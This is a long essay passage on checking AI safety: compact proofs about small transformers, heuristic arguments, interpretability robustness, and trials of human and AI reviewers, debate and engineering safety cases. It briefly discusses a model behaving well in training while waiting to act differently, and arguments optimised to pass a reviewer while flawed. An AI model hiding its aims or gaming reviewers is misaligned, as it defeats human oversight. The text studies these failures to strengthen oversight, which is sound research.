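The definition is precise, but somebody has to choose the default. Suppose a chatbot gives a worried patient correct but frightening information, and the patient stops taking a medicine. Whether the chatbot harmed the patient depends on whether the default is silence, a vaguer answer, or the advice of a good doctor. A proof has to assume one of these defaults, and people who would have chosen another have no reason to accept its conclusion.

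A developer might try to avoid the problem by training a classifier to recognize harmful replies, and then proving that the chatbot never sends a reply the classifier flags. That proof would be as easy as the one for the gate that passes only approved replies, but it would not show whether the classifier recognizes harm. That is the question the public cares about, and answering it requires experiments.

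So the approach looks most promising where engineers already know how to write specifications, and it is weakest for open-ended conversation and advice. Its supporters may be right that AI will make world models and specifications much easier to write. But people would still have to read them, and an AI-written specification could have the same faults as Meta's textbook translations.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

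The British government's research agency ARIA has put £59 million into these ideas through a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects*, as it stood in 2026, describes the aim as showing that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical software, and physical systems that depend on software. The agents would do much of the verifying, but mostly of systems other than themselves, such as those that keep infrastructure running. This avoids the hardest specification problems, because engineers can explain what a power grid must never do.

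The programme includes theoretical work on a shared language for world models, specifications and proof certificates. ARIA wants the researchers to produce a single definition of this language, about as long as a dissertation. Several theory projects had closed by 2026, including one on the core representation and one on learning theory. Others were still active, including an Oxford project on certifying AI agents. ARIA was also accepting applications for work on cybersecurity, where the lessons from seL4 and CompCert apply most directly.

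The language is also meant to describe neural-network controllers and certificates that they meet their specifications. The reservoir proof was short because it depended on a single override rule and ignored the AI system. Without such a rule, the proof has to account for what the network's weights do.

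## Whether arguments about trained networks have to be long

A trained network is a list of numbers that nobody chose one by one, and a proof about its behaviour has to start from that list. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured how long such proofs are for a network of about 8,300 numbers, where a large chatbot has many billions. The network was small enough for them to test on every possible input. They did so, and then tried to prove as much as they could about it with less work than the testing took.

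### The largest of four numbers

The network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63, such as 17, 40, 38 and 5, and has to output the largest. It is a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, cut down to a single "attention" step, which takes a weighted average of information about the four numbers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92 percent of inputs.

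The network has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. The brute-force proof runs the network on all of them and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the network works, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. It is also completely impractical for much larger models. For a chatbot that reads 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, the number of possible inputs has 470 digits.

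To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues used mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a network's parameters what method it follows. This network follows a simple method. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by 1, then copies the number with the most weight. In the example, 40 gets about 92 percent of the weight, 38 gets about 8 percent, and the other two get almost none. The order of the numbers makes hardly any difference.

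This allows a much shorter proof. Suppose the largest number is 40 and the last is 5. The last number matters because the network answers from that position. How strongly the network favors any wrong answer is essentially a weighted average of what each number contributes, so filling the remaining places with a mixture of 17s and 38s can't be worse than filling them all with whichever of the two is worse. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. That leaves fewer than 200,000 cases, and the proof saves more work by reusing intermediate results.

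An even shorter proof covers the numbers only two at a time. It groups all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.31% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, with cruder handling of worst cases | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

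The proof with three numbers at a time is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Most of the detail in the brute-force proof was therefore unnecessary. But safety claims are usually about rare failures, and the loss looks much worse when measured by failure rate. The networks fail on 0.08 percent of inputs, while the shorter proof shows only that they fail on at most 4.69 percent, nearly 60 times as many.

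These operation counts measure only the computer's work. Each proof also includes a general argument, for people to read, that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. That argument is almost trivial for brute force, but the proof that works with three numbers at a time needs an intricate theorem about weighted averages. Shortening the computer's part can therefore lengthen the part people read, although an expert has to check the general argument only once for all 151 networks.

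### How small errors become large bounds

The shortest proofs lose so much accuracy because of small irregularities in the weights. Gross and colleagues traced how this happens in one of the networks.

The network has a score for every combination of a last number and another number, and this score determines how much weight the other number gets. The scores form a 64-by-64 table, which is the product of four smaller matrices. One pattern, that larger numbers score higher, accounts for nearly all of the table. By the usual measure, this pattern has a strength of about 7,440, and the next strongest has less than 15.

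Removing the main pattern and some weaker ones leaves a table of small errors. Moving up by one number adds about 7 to the score on average, and errors in the same row differ by at most 1.85. So the errors are too small to make the network give 39 more weight than 40.

The difficulty is that finding the figure of 1.85 means multiplying out the four matrices, which a shorter proof is meant to avoid. A cheaper way is to ask how much a matrix can stretch an arrow. Comparing two entries in a row is the same as applying the table to an arrow that goes one unit forward in one direction and one unit back in another. That arrow has length √2, so the difference is at most √2 times the greatest stretch. This gives several possible bounds:

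1. The error table as a whole stretches an arrow by at most 7.6. Multiplying by √2 gives a bound of 10.7.
2. The four matrices behind it stretch arrows by at most about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. These multiply to about 30, which gives a bound of about 43.
3. A cruder measure of each matrix's size, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is quicker to compute. The four sizes are a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10. They multiply to 1,932, which gives a bound of 2,732.

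With a bound of 10.7, a proof can still show that the network gives more weight to the larger of two numbers if they are at least 2 apart. With a bound of 43, they have to be about 7 apart. With a bound of 2,732, they would have to be about 390 apart, but the numbers only go up to 63, so the proof shows nothing.

The bounds grow because each multiplication is treated as the worst case, in which the first matrix stretches a vector as far as it can, in exactly the direction that the next matrix stretches most. In the real network the directions are mostly unrelated, and the errors largely cancel. A proof has to show that they cancel, but Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why this "structureless" noise doesn't build up.

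More careful methods lower the bound, in one case to 5.67, which is enough to prove that this network is at least 78.4 percent accurate. A version of that method that uses less computation gives a bound of 97. Handling another part of the network with similarly little computation reduced the provable accuracy to 29.3 percent.

### Larger networks

Errors can grow from layer to layer in the same way, and large networks have many layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sets out a method for building proofs automatically, without anyone having to work out each network's mechanism by hand. The method starts from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all the original network's layers as a combination of recognizable features. If each layer can multiply an existing error by at most K, then the error after a layer is at most K times the error before it,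 plus any error in the description of that layer.

Suppose K is 3 and every layer adds an error of 0.01. The bound is 0.4 after four layers, which may be tolerable, but about 2,700 after twelve. The paper tried the method on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories in English. The bounds were informative for one type of layer by itself but too loose to show anything about the whole model.

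Researchers who report that part of a language model responds to some concept have often inferred this from a simpler stand-in network trained to imitate that part. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests how well these inferences hold up when the wording of the input changes slightly. In one example, the stand-in's most active features for a sentence were about growing a pathogen. After a synonym replaced one word, the most active features were about workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would have let a dangerous request through.

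They tested nine pairings of a model with a stand-in. Swapping one word could replace, on average across layers, about nine of the 20 most active features in the worst pairing and about two in the best. They also calculated guaranteed limits on how far a stand-in's output can differ from the output it imitates. For GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, these limits became looser in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger mismatches there, so the looser limits reflect a weakness in the stand-ins and not just in the method of proof.

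A list of active features is a short version that a reviewer would like to rely on, but like the outline of the four-colour theorem, it may be accurate and still not justify the conclusion. Ladner and Althoff got much better stand-ins by training them to be easy to verify. For one layer of GPT-2, this reduced the guaranteed limit on the mismatch by about 90 percent and the number of features used by 81 percent. Even so, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to stay active when the wording changed. Part of the reason is GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next word in 21 percent of the one-word swaps.

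### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that helped fund the work on compact proofs, concluded from that work that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that a proof must allow for every way parts of a network might interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question. Proving that a pattern is absent is often very hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though a tenth is the obvious estimate because no one has found any reason for zeros to be more or less common than other digits.

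*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposed making this kind of reasoning precise. Its default is to estimate the average of two quantities' product as the product of their averages, unless there is specific information about how the quantities are related. Suppose a harmful request gets past one safeguard 1 time in 100, and past another 1 time in 100. The default estimate is that it gets past both 1 time in 10,000. If both safeguards turn out to use the same classifier, the estimate might rise to nearly 1 in 100. The paper calls such an estimate a heuristic argument. Unlike a proof, it can turn out to be wrong when someone notices a new pattern.

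Gross and colleagues' table of errors shows how well this can work. They replaced the leftover entries in the four matrices with random numbers of similar sizes, and the largest difference within a row of the product was about 1.31. That is much closer to the true figure of 1.85 than any bound they could prove, but it is too low by about four times the normal variation between random trials. They suspect that training left larger errors among the larger numbers, where errors do less harm. An estimate that is too low makes a system look safer than it is. A valid bound can't err in that direction, though it can be too high to be useful.

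Gabriel Wu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also wrote a heuristic argument to estimate the network's overall accuracy. ARC reports that the argument's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

If a heuristic argument can be wrong, a reviewer needs some way to tell a good one from a bad one. ARC suggests measuring how much a behaviour should still surprise someone who knows the explanation, and adding the information needed to state the explanation itself. Its example is a circuit with eight true-or-false inputs whose output is true for all 256 combinations:

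- **No explanation:** each of the 256 outputs could have been true or false, so the total is 256 bits.
- **The last gate is an OR gate:** this takes 1 bit to state. An OR gate gives "true" three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the 256 outputs are less surprising, and the total falls to about 107 bits.
- **The bottom half of the circuit is the exact opposite of the top half:** this takes 23 bits to state, including the fact about the last gate. No surprise is left, because "this or not this" is always true.

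The last explanation is also a proof, but an explanation can get a good total without being one. The method puts length and accuracy on the same scale, so a longer explanation is better only if it removes more surprise than it adds.

### What ARC can estimate so far

ARC's strongest results are for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. For example, suppose a neuron's input follows the standard bell curve, and the neuron leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A formula gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs would typically give an estimate that is off by about 0.006.

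Wu and colleagues carry summaries like this from each layer to the next, tracking averages, how neurons vary together, and finer departures from a bell curve. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, their method beat random sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. They proved that its advantage grows with the width of the network, though deeper networks are harder for it.

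The advantage is larger for rarer events, which is promising for safety because sampling is least useful there. But training gives a network the kind of structure that random weights lack. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, and nobody has one for the messages people send to a chatbot. ARC had earlier tried to estimate the probability of rare outputs from trained models. *Low probability estimation* reports that methods using the models' internals beat simple sampling, and that ARC then moved to random networks to develop the theory.

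A successful heuristic argument might be far too long for a person to read. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contrasts the partial, human understanding that most interpretability research aims for with ARC's goal of "full, algorithmic understanding". An algorithm would take the explanation as input and compute the estimate, and the explanation could be as large as the network. People would have to trust the algorithm and the search that found the explanation, much as they trust Lean's kernel. But unlike the kernel, which rejects invalid steps, the algorithm could not detect that the explanation was missing an important pattern.

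An objection raised in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* concerns one such pattern: a model might behave well in training only because it is waiting for a chance to act differently. An explanation of why the model performs well in training need not mention this, so a search for the shortest explanation could leave it out. ARC replied in 2026 that it had much clearer answers to most such questions than a year earlier, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

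Paul Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, and describes its plan in *Returning to ARC* as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a behaviour is not much harder than finding the behaviour was. He gives the second bet less than even odds, and gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

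### The case that length is unavoidable

One reason to expect long safety arguments is that networks contain so much detail. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak suspects that the algorithms inside AI systems are inherently "messy". If so, no description simple enough to understand will be accurate in as many as 99.999 percent of cases. The network that finds the largest of four numbers is consistent with this view. One sentence describes its method, and knowing that method was enough to prove 95 percent accuracy, but the remaining few percentage points depended on details that Gross and colleagues could only check by brute force.

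Human values may not have a short description either. Barak points out that the US Constitution, laws and regulations take up hundreds of thousands of pages, and that courts still have to settle conflicts between them. He expects AI systems to need detailed rules too. The experiments can't test this, because "name the largest number" is about as short as a specification can be. But a long set of rules does not always need a single long argument. People can use a tax code without anyone knowing all of it, because most questions depend on a few sections. No one knows whether most safety questions would also depend on only a few rules.

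A safety argument also has to cover a vast number of situations, but this seems to me the weakest reason to expect a long one. A large number of cases doesn't make a proof long if the same reasoning covers many of them. Fewer than 200,000 cases covered 16.8 million inputs, and the argument for the reservoir override covers every possible sequence of the AI system's decisions in a few lines. Arguments become long when cases interact or when each needs its own treatment.

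Nobody has shown that any trained network of practical interest lacks a short safety argument. The worst-case theorems are about all possible systems, and the measurements cover only the best proofs found so far. Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shrank 200-fold in five days, so the measured proofs may be far from the shortest. But on present evidence, a developer is unlikely to get a short argument with a tight guarantee for an ordinary large model.

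### Building only what can be checked

Connor Leahy, the chief executive of the AI company Conjecture, thinks developers should not build a system by methods they don't understand and then try to secure it. He argues that proving well-written software secure can be fairly easy, but proving that 175 billion numbers from an unknown process are safe may be impossible. He compares the difficulty to that of the Collatz conjecture, which is about a very simple procedure and has resisted proof for decades. He would instead have developers use ordinary code wherever possible, keep the neural parts small and contained, and decline to build anything whose behaviour they couldn't ensure.

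Some evidence suggests that training for simplicity works. *Interactions between crosscoder features* added a penalty when several features had a large effect on the same neuron. The penalty raised the share of a neuron's activity due to its main feature from 30 to 60 percent with essentially no loss in how well the crosscoder described the model. Raising the share to 92 percent increased the description's error by about 25 percent. Ladner and Althoff's retrained stand-ins also became easier to verify.

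Both experiments simplified the description of a model without changing the model, so they don't show how much ability a model would lose if its developer made it simpler. If the losses follow the same pattern, the first simplifications would reduce ability only slightly, and developers would have little excuse for not looking for them.

Refusing to build what can't be checked would mean giving up much more. If checking means a proof about the whole model, this policy would rule out every large language model now in use, since the method that works on a single layer can't yet prove anything useful about a story-writing model with 33 million parameters. Leahy accepts that choosing powerful systems over understandable ones is a political decision that technical work can't settle. A company that refuses to build a system it can't check does not stop its competitors from building one.

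### Proofs as evidence of understanding

Other researchers value proofs mainly as a sign that someone understands the system. Someone who understands why a sorting program works can usually prove that it does with little extra effort. These researchers argue that a team that can't prove anything about its AI system probably doesn't understand it well enough to predict whether it is safe. They add that engineers normally rely on understanding first and use tests to catch what they missed. An engineer who is unsure about a beam can make it twice as strong, but nobody knows which quantity to increase to make an AI system safer.

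Their critics reply that words such as "deception" may have no exact definition. If so, there is nothing precise to prove, although testers can still recognize clear examples.

The experiments support part of this view. When Gross and colleagues compared proofs of the same length, they got tighter bounds on the networks that their explanation fitted better, so *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade an explanation's accuracy and simplicity. A short proof that gives a tight bound is strong evidence that whoever wrote it has understood something real about the network.

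The lack of a proof is much weaker evidence that researchers don't understand a network than a proof is that they do. Gross and colleagues could describe their network's method in a sentence and predict its answer almost every time, yet some of their shortest proofs guaranteed less than 30 percent accuracy. They understood the method but couldn't show with a short proof that the leftover noise was harmless.

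A reviewer could test understanding more directly by asking developers to predict, from their explanation alone, how a model will behave on inputs they haven't tried. Developers of today's large models would fail even an easy version of this test. Christiano gives the example of simple, randomly generated mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves most of them, but nobody can work out its success rate from its weights, so they have to run the model and count.

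## Trials of how well reviewers find errors

Nobody can yet prove much about a large model or predict its behaviour from its weights, so most of a safety argument has to be ordinary reasoning about test results, which someone has to check for mistakes. Medical journals have measured how well people do this by planting errors in papers and counting how many the referees find.

In a trial published in 1998, Godlee and colleagues took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report commented on an average of two of the eight. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a difference.

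The BMJ then ran a larger trial, sending 607 of its reviewers three papers in turn, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that the average reviewer found 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Reviewers most often caught a biased method of assigning participants to groups.

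*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) compared untrained reviewers with reviewers who were trained after reviewing a first paper. In the second paper, reviewers who had attended a one-day workshop found 2.96 major errors on average, those who had received a self-study package found 3.14, and untrained reviewers found 2.13. Six months later the gap was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* covers ten trials and concludes that training may have little or no effect on the quality of reviews.

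The BMJ's papers were of ordinary length and covered subjects relevant to every branch of medicine, such as medical records. Most reviewers probably lacked time or attention more than knowledge. They spent a little under two hours on each paper, according to figures in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*. Nobody defended the errors or tried to distract reviewers from them.

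Reviewers often reached the right verdict anyway. Even in the untrained group, 76 percent recommended rejecting the second paper, and Schroter and colleagues note that some may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject it. Reviewers could do this because the papers had so many errors. If a reviewer has a 30 percent chance of noticing each error, independently, the chance of noticing at least one of nine is 96 percent. If a safety argument had a single fatal error, the same reviewer would have a 30 percent chance of noticing it.

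### AI reviewers on research papers

Since late 2025, researchers have run similar trials on AI reviewers. *FLAWS* (2025) used errors that each undermine a key claim of a peer-reviewed paper, and *ProReviewer* (2026) used papers that each had one faulty finding, result or conclusion. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), Nguyen, Hao and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak altered some sentences and deleted others. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues also gave the reviewers copies without planted errors, to count false alarms.

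| Trial | Planted errors | Share the best system found |
|---|---|---|
| *FLAWS* | 713 | 39%, with ten guesses per error |
| *ProReviewer* | 115, one per paper | 27% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Several in each of 24 papers | 72% |
| Litvak | 100 in ten psychology papers | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 in 15 papers | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 in 15 papers | 81% |

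These figures look much better than the referees' three errors out of nine, but the comparison isn't fair because the papers and errors were different. The results also depend heavily on how subtle the errors are. Litvak had to discard a first set because the models found those errors too easily. Newer models already exist and may well miss fewer errors.

Zubeldia and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by giving the same AI agent, with the same tools, two different prompts. When asked in one sentence to write a referee report, the agent read each astrophysics paper, replied, and found 29 percent of the errors. With detailed instructions, it wrote and ran scripts to check calculations and found 61 percent. But it never opened the works the papers cited, although it could have, and it caught only 27 percent of the errors about them. Skepthical, the team's own system, has to fetch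 the cited papers and caught 47 percent of those errors. Someone who commissions a review of a safety case might likewise require reviewers to open the underlying test records, rather than just giving them access.

For most systems, less than 10 percent of the objections to the clean copies were clearly wrong. Objections to the mathematics were false much more often, 30 percent of the time in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. Nguyen and colleagues also ran a public reviewing website, where users voted on a small fraction of the comments, liking 407 and disliking 283. Users most often disliked a comment because it was a false alarm.

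Every system missed the same seven of Litvak's 100 errors, all of them deletions. One removed a psychology paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a reader should ask whether they tried many measures and published only the ones that worked. The same question matters for a safety case, since a developer can leave out an unfavourable test without writing anything false.

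Planted errors may not resemble the ones that authors make by accident. FrontierMath, a collection of 350 difficult mathematics problems written by experts to test AI, gives some evidence about real mistakes. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had also reviewed the problems, the share with errors came to 42 percent. Epoch AI, the organization behind the collection, revised 135 problems and removed 12.

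*K2-Horizon* (2026) introduces a test of how well models find errors in research mathematics papers. It warns that AI-written arguments can read well and still contain a fundamental mistake that takes an expert a long time to find. Models tend to confuse serious errors with harmless typos, because either can involve only a couple of symbols.

### AI reviewers on proofs

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six AI models judged AI-written olympiad proofs that human experts had already graded. The proofs were short and not designed to mislead. The models scored from 77 to 88 percent, where each score is the average of the share of correct proofs the model accepted and the share of flawed proofs it rejected.

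The models typically accepted flawed proofs in one of two ways. Sometimes they repeated the faulty step and endorsed it. At other times they identified a missing justification, invented one, and passed the proof without mentioning the gap. Charitable human readers also fill in missing justifications, which is dangerous in a safety review because the argument on file still has the gap.

Naik and colleagues exploited this habit by prompting the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial. Twelve such prompts together caught nearly all of 140 flawed proofs, although the strictest prompt alone caught only 108. But some of these prompts also led the model to reject more than a third of correct proofs. For general use, the researchers chose a different set of twelve checks and accepted a proof if it passed at least eight.

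### Experiments with debaters and critics

In the trials described so far, reviewers worked alone. In debate, the judge also hears an opponent's objections, and people have been testing this since before 2025. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time by design. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which stronger advisers made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often.

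*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the earlier debate results as mixed. Debate beat consultancy when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. When judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judges answer alone. Some of the early benefit may therefore have come from giving judges information rather than from finding flaws in an argument.

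Carro and colleagues then ran their own trial, in which 507 judges had to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology. One question was whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of an AI model argued for the two statements, so one copy always defended a falsehood. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

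Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, whereas a single adviser produced no improvement. Random guessing would have scored 50 percent. Panels of judges using weighted votes reached 65.3 percent. AI judges gave less consistent results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent.

These judges lacked knowledge and had only about 600 words to learn from. The AI judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lacked skill instead. They saw the whole of a programming problem or visual puzzle, along with a stronger model's solution. A critic could agree or disagree with the solution, and no one had to defend an answer they thought was wrong.

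Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges in those pairings also did much less checking after they received a critique, and summarized its objection as if it were testimony. Further rounds of argument added almost no benefit beyond that of a single critique.

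This suggests that one good critic could be worth having for a long safety argument, even without a full debate. But the critic has to be better than the reviewer at spotting errors, and the reviewer has to check what the critic says. Five pairings are too few to show that the same conditions would hold elsewhere, particularly where no program can confirm the right answer.

### When two reviewers miss the same error

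A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers miss different things. Suppose each misses 20 percent of errors. If their misses are independent, both will overlook 4 percent. More generally, if each misses a share m and the correlation between their misses is r, both overlook m² + r × m(1 − m). For m = 0.2, this gives:

| Correlation between the reviewers | Errors both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
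| 0 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 7 |
| 0.54 | 13 |
| 1 | 20 |

Zubeldia and colleagues measured correlations between 0.2 and 0.54 for pairs of AI reviewers on the astrophysics papers. At those correlations, a second reviewer would still be worthwhile, but both would miss about two to three times as many errors as they would if they were independent. For numerical errors, the correlation between Skepthical and the agent with detailed instructions was only about 0.04. Skepthical caught 80 percent of these errors and the agent caught 91 percent, so together they would miss about 2 percent.

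Larger panels help less than their size suggests. If every pair of k judges has correlation r, the panel is equivalent to about k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, making them equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. By the same formula, an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to no more than 2.6 independent votes.

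Using different models as reviewers makes their errors somewhat less correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), AI judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A panel of ten was still worth only 3.51 independent judges. The judges were answering short questions, so the figures may differ for reviewers searching a long document.

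The planted-error trials show a similar pattern. Nguyen and colleagues pooled the findings of six models, which found between 33 and 72 percent of the errors individually and 83 percent together. If the models had missed errors independently, and all errors had been equally hard to find, together they would have missed less than 1 percent instead of 17 percent. Pooling helped, but all six models missed many of the same errors.

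A person may complement an AI reviewer better than a second AI would. Nguyen and colleagues found that human referees and AI systems reviewing 70 machine-learning papers mostly commented on different paragraphs. The referees wrote 39 percent of the comments overall but 80 percent of those about novelty or the paper as a whole. However, nobody knew which comments were right, so some of the difference could come from the referees and the AI systems raising different false alarms.

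### From twenty pages to thousands

Zubeldia and colleagues excluded papers longer than 20 pages, and none of the trials measured how the miss rate changes with length. Reviewers of a longer argument could also raise more objections than anyone can assess. Nguyen and colleagues' best system made an average of 19 comments on the first ten pages of a conference paper. At that rate, it would make 9,500 comments on a 5,000-page safety argument. Someone who spent ten minutes on each would need about 40 weeks of full-time work, even if every comment were correct.

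Long arguments also fail in ways these trials hardly tested, such as the dropped hypotheses and the missing quasithin case in the classification of finite simple groups. To test how well modular review catches such errors, someone would have to divide a long argument among several reviewers and plant mistakes in the connections between its parts.

No one in the planted-error trials revised the rest of a paper to hide a mistake. An author who wants to deceive can try many versions and submit one that passes. Suppose a reviewer misses 20 percent of errors, and the author can privately test ten flawed versions on a copy of that reviewer. If each version has an independent 20 percent chance of passing, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one will pass. An AI developer may do something similar by accident if it trains a model to write safety arguments and rewards the ones that reviewers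 like.

### Whether good work is easier than a good fake

Alignment researchers have debated in an online forum whether proposals for making AI safe are easier to judge than to write. If they are, people could hand much of the research to AI systems and accept only the proposals that survive review. Reviewers could reject many good proposals without much harm, since an AI system could write more, but they must almost never accept a bad one.

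The optimistic participants conceded that in a short evaluation, fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work. They expected this to reverse as evaluations became longer and well-informed critics pointed out flaws, because a fake would have to survive every objection. They also thought that which is easier depends on the kind of work.

Sceptics answered with a counting argument. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would look promising to a reviewer, and only 2¹⁰⁰ of those describe something that works. Then a promising document picked at random has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of working. More time for review reduces the number of promising documents, but if five years of expert review still left 2¹⁵⁰, almost all of them would be wrong.

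The optimists replied that the same count would also rule out proposals by people, and that it gives the same discouraging result for any imperfect reviewer. They preferred to imagine delegating the work to capable people with no conscience. The sceptics thought the comparison with ordinary human authors was misleading, because people make honest mistakes but nobody has selected their proposals for looking sound while being unsound. A human author can also explain how they reached an idea, and faking a whole line of thought is harder than faking a conclusion.

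Both sides used cryptography as an example. Optimists said that recognizing a good cipher is clearly easier than inventing one, and that recognizing an attack is easier than finding it. A sceptic pointed out that cryptographers spent far more effort learning what attacks to look for than designing AES, a widely used cipher, and that they still cannot prove it secure. The sceptic thought alignment was harder than cryptography and more like philosophy, where people have often accepted informal arguments with hidden flaws.

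The counting argument is weak on its own, because no author picks documents at random. Its more serious point is that selecting for persuasiveness does not also select for truth, so something else has to, such as critics who can find the flaws. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that a capable critic can partly do this on problems with checkable answers. But the trials lasted minutes or hours, and both sides already expect deception to be easier over such short periods.

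A direct test would ask one team to write a sound safety argument and another to write a flawed one that passes review, with reviewers given months to work and the help of good critics. If the second team needed more time than the first, that would support the optimists. None of these trials compared how much effort the two tasks take.

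## Decades of safety cases in engineering

Engineers have worked with long safety arguments for decades. Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of safety cases in the British nuclear industry to 1965. Engineers now also write them for railways, military aircraft, cars and tall buildings. The regulator typically sets a goal and leaves the operator to argue that its system meets it.

The main alternative to a safety case is a standard that lists what a developer has to do. DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, has 71 objectives for the most critical programs, 33 of which require independence (Rushby 2017). The next level down has 69 objectives, 21 of which require independence. A developer who follows the standard doesn't have to argue that the objectives are enough to ensure safety, because the people who wrote it have already made that judgement. With a safety case, the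 developer has to supply that argument as well as the evidence.

### How engineers build a large case

An example in the British military's manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, starts from the claim that an aircraft is acceptably safe for a given operation in a given environment. The engineers must first specify which aircraft they mean, with which equipment, and where and how crews will fly it. They then split the claim into two claims, that the aircraft is safe to operate and that people are operating it safely. The second depends partly on whether the crews are competent.

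Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), in which claims are "goals" and pieces of evidence are "solutions". A simplified GSN version of the argument about crews, applied to night flying, might look like this:

- **Goal 1:** all crew members are competent to fly at night. **Context:** a list of crew roles and the skills each one needs.
  - **Strategy:** argue from qualifications, recent practice and regular tests.
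    - **Goal 2:** everyone is either qualified or flying with a qualified instructor. **Solution:** training records and instructors' certificates.
    - **Goal 3:** every qualified person has flown enough at night recently. **Solution:** logbooks.
    - **Goal 4:** examiners regularly test everyone. **Solution:** reports of the test flights.

In a safety case drawn as a diagram, goals are rectangles, strategies are parallelograms and solutions are circles, with arrows from each claim to whatever supports it. A reader who doubts a claim can follow the arrows down to the evidence.

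Goal 2 takes its cautious wording from the manual. The simpler claim that all crew members are qualified would be false, because training units have to fly with people who are still learning. Other claims depend on assumptions that belong elsewhere in the case. For example, the claim that the flying orders deal with the hazards assumes that somebody has identified all the credible hazards.

The official responsible for buying an aircraft first owns its safety case, then passes it to the person responsible for flying operations. That person has to judge that each risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. At major milestones, the owner writes a report setting out the argument, and other officials endorse it. Individual pieces of evidence also have owners, who are supposed to speak up when the evidence weakens.

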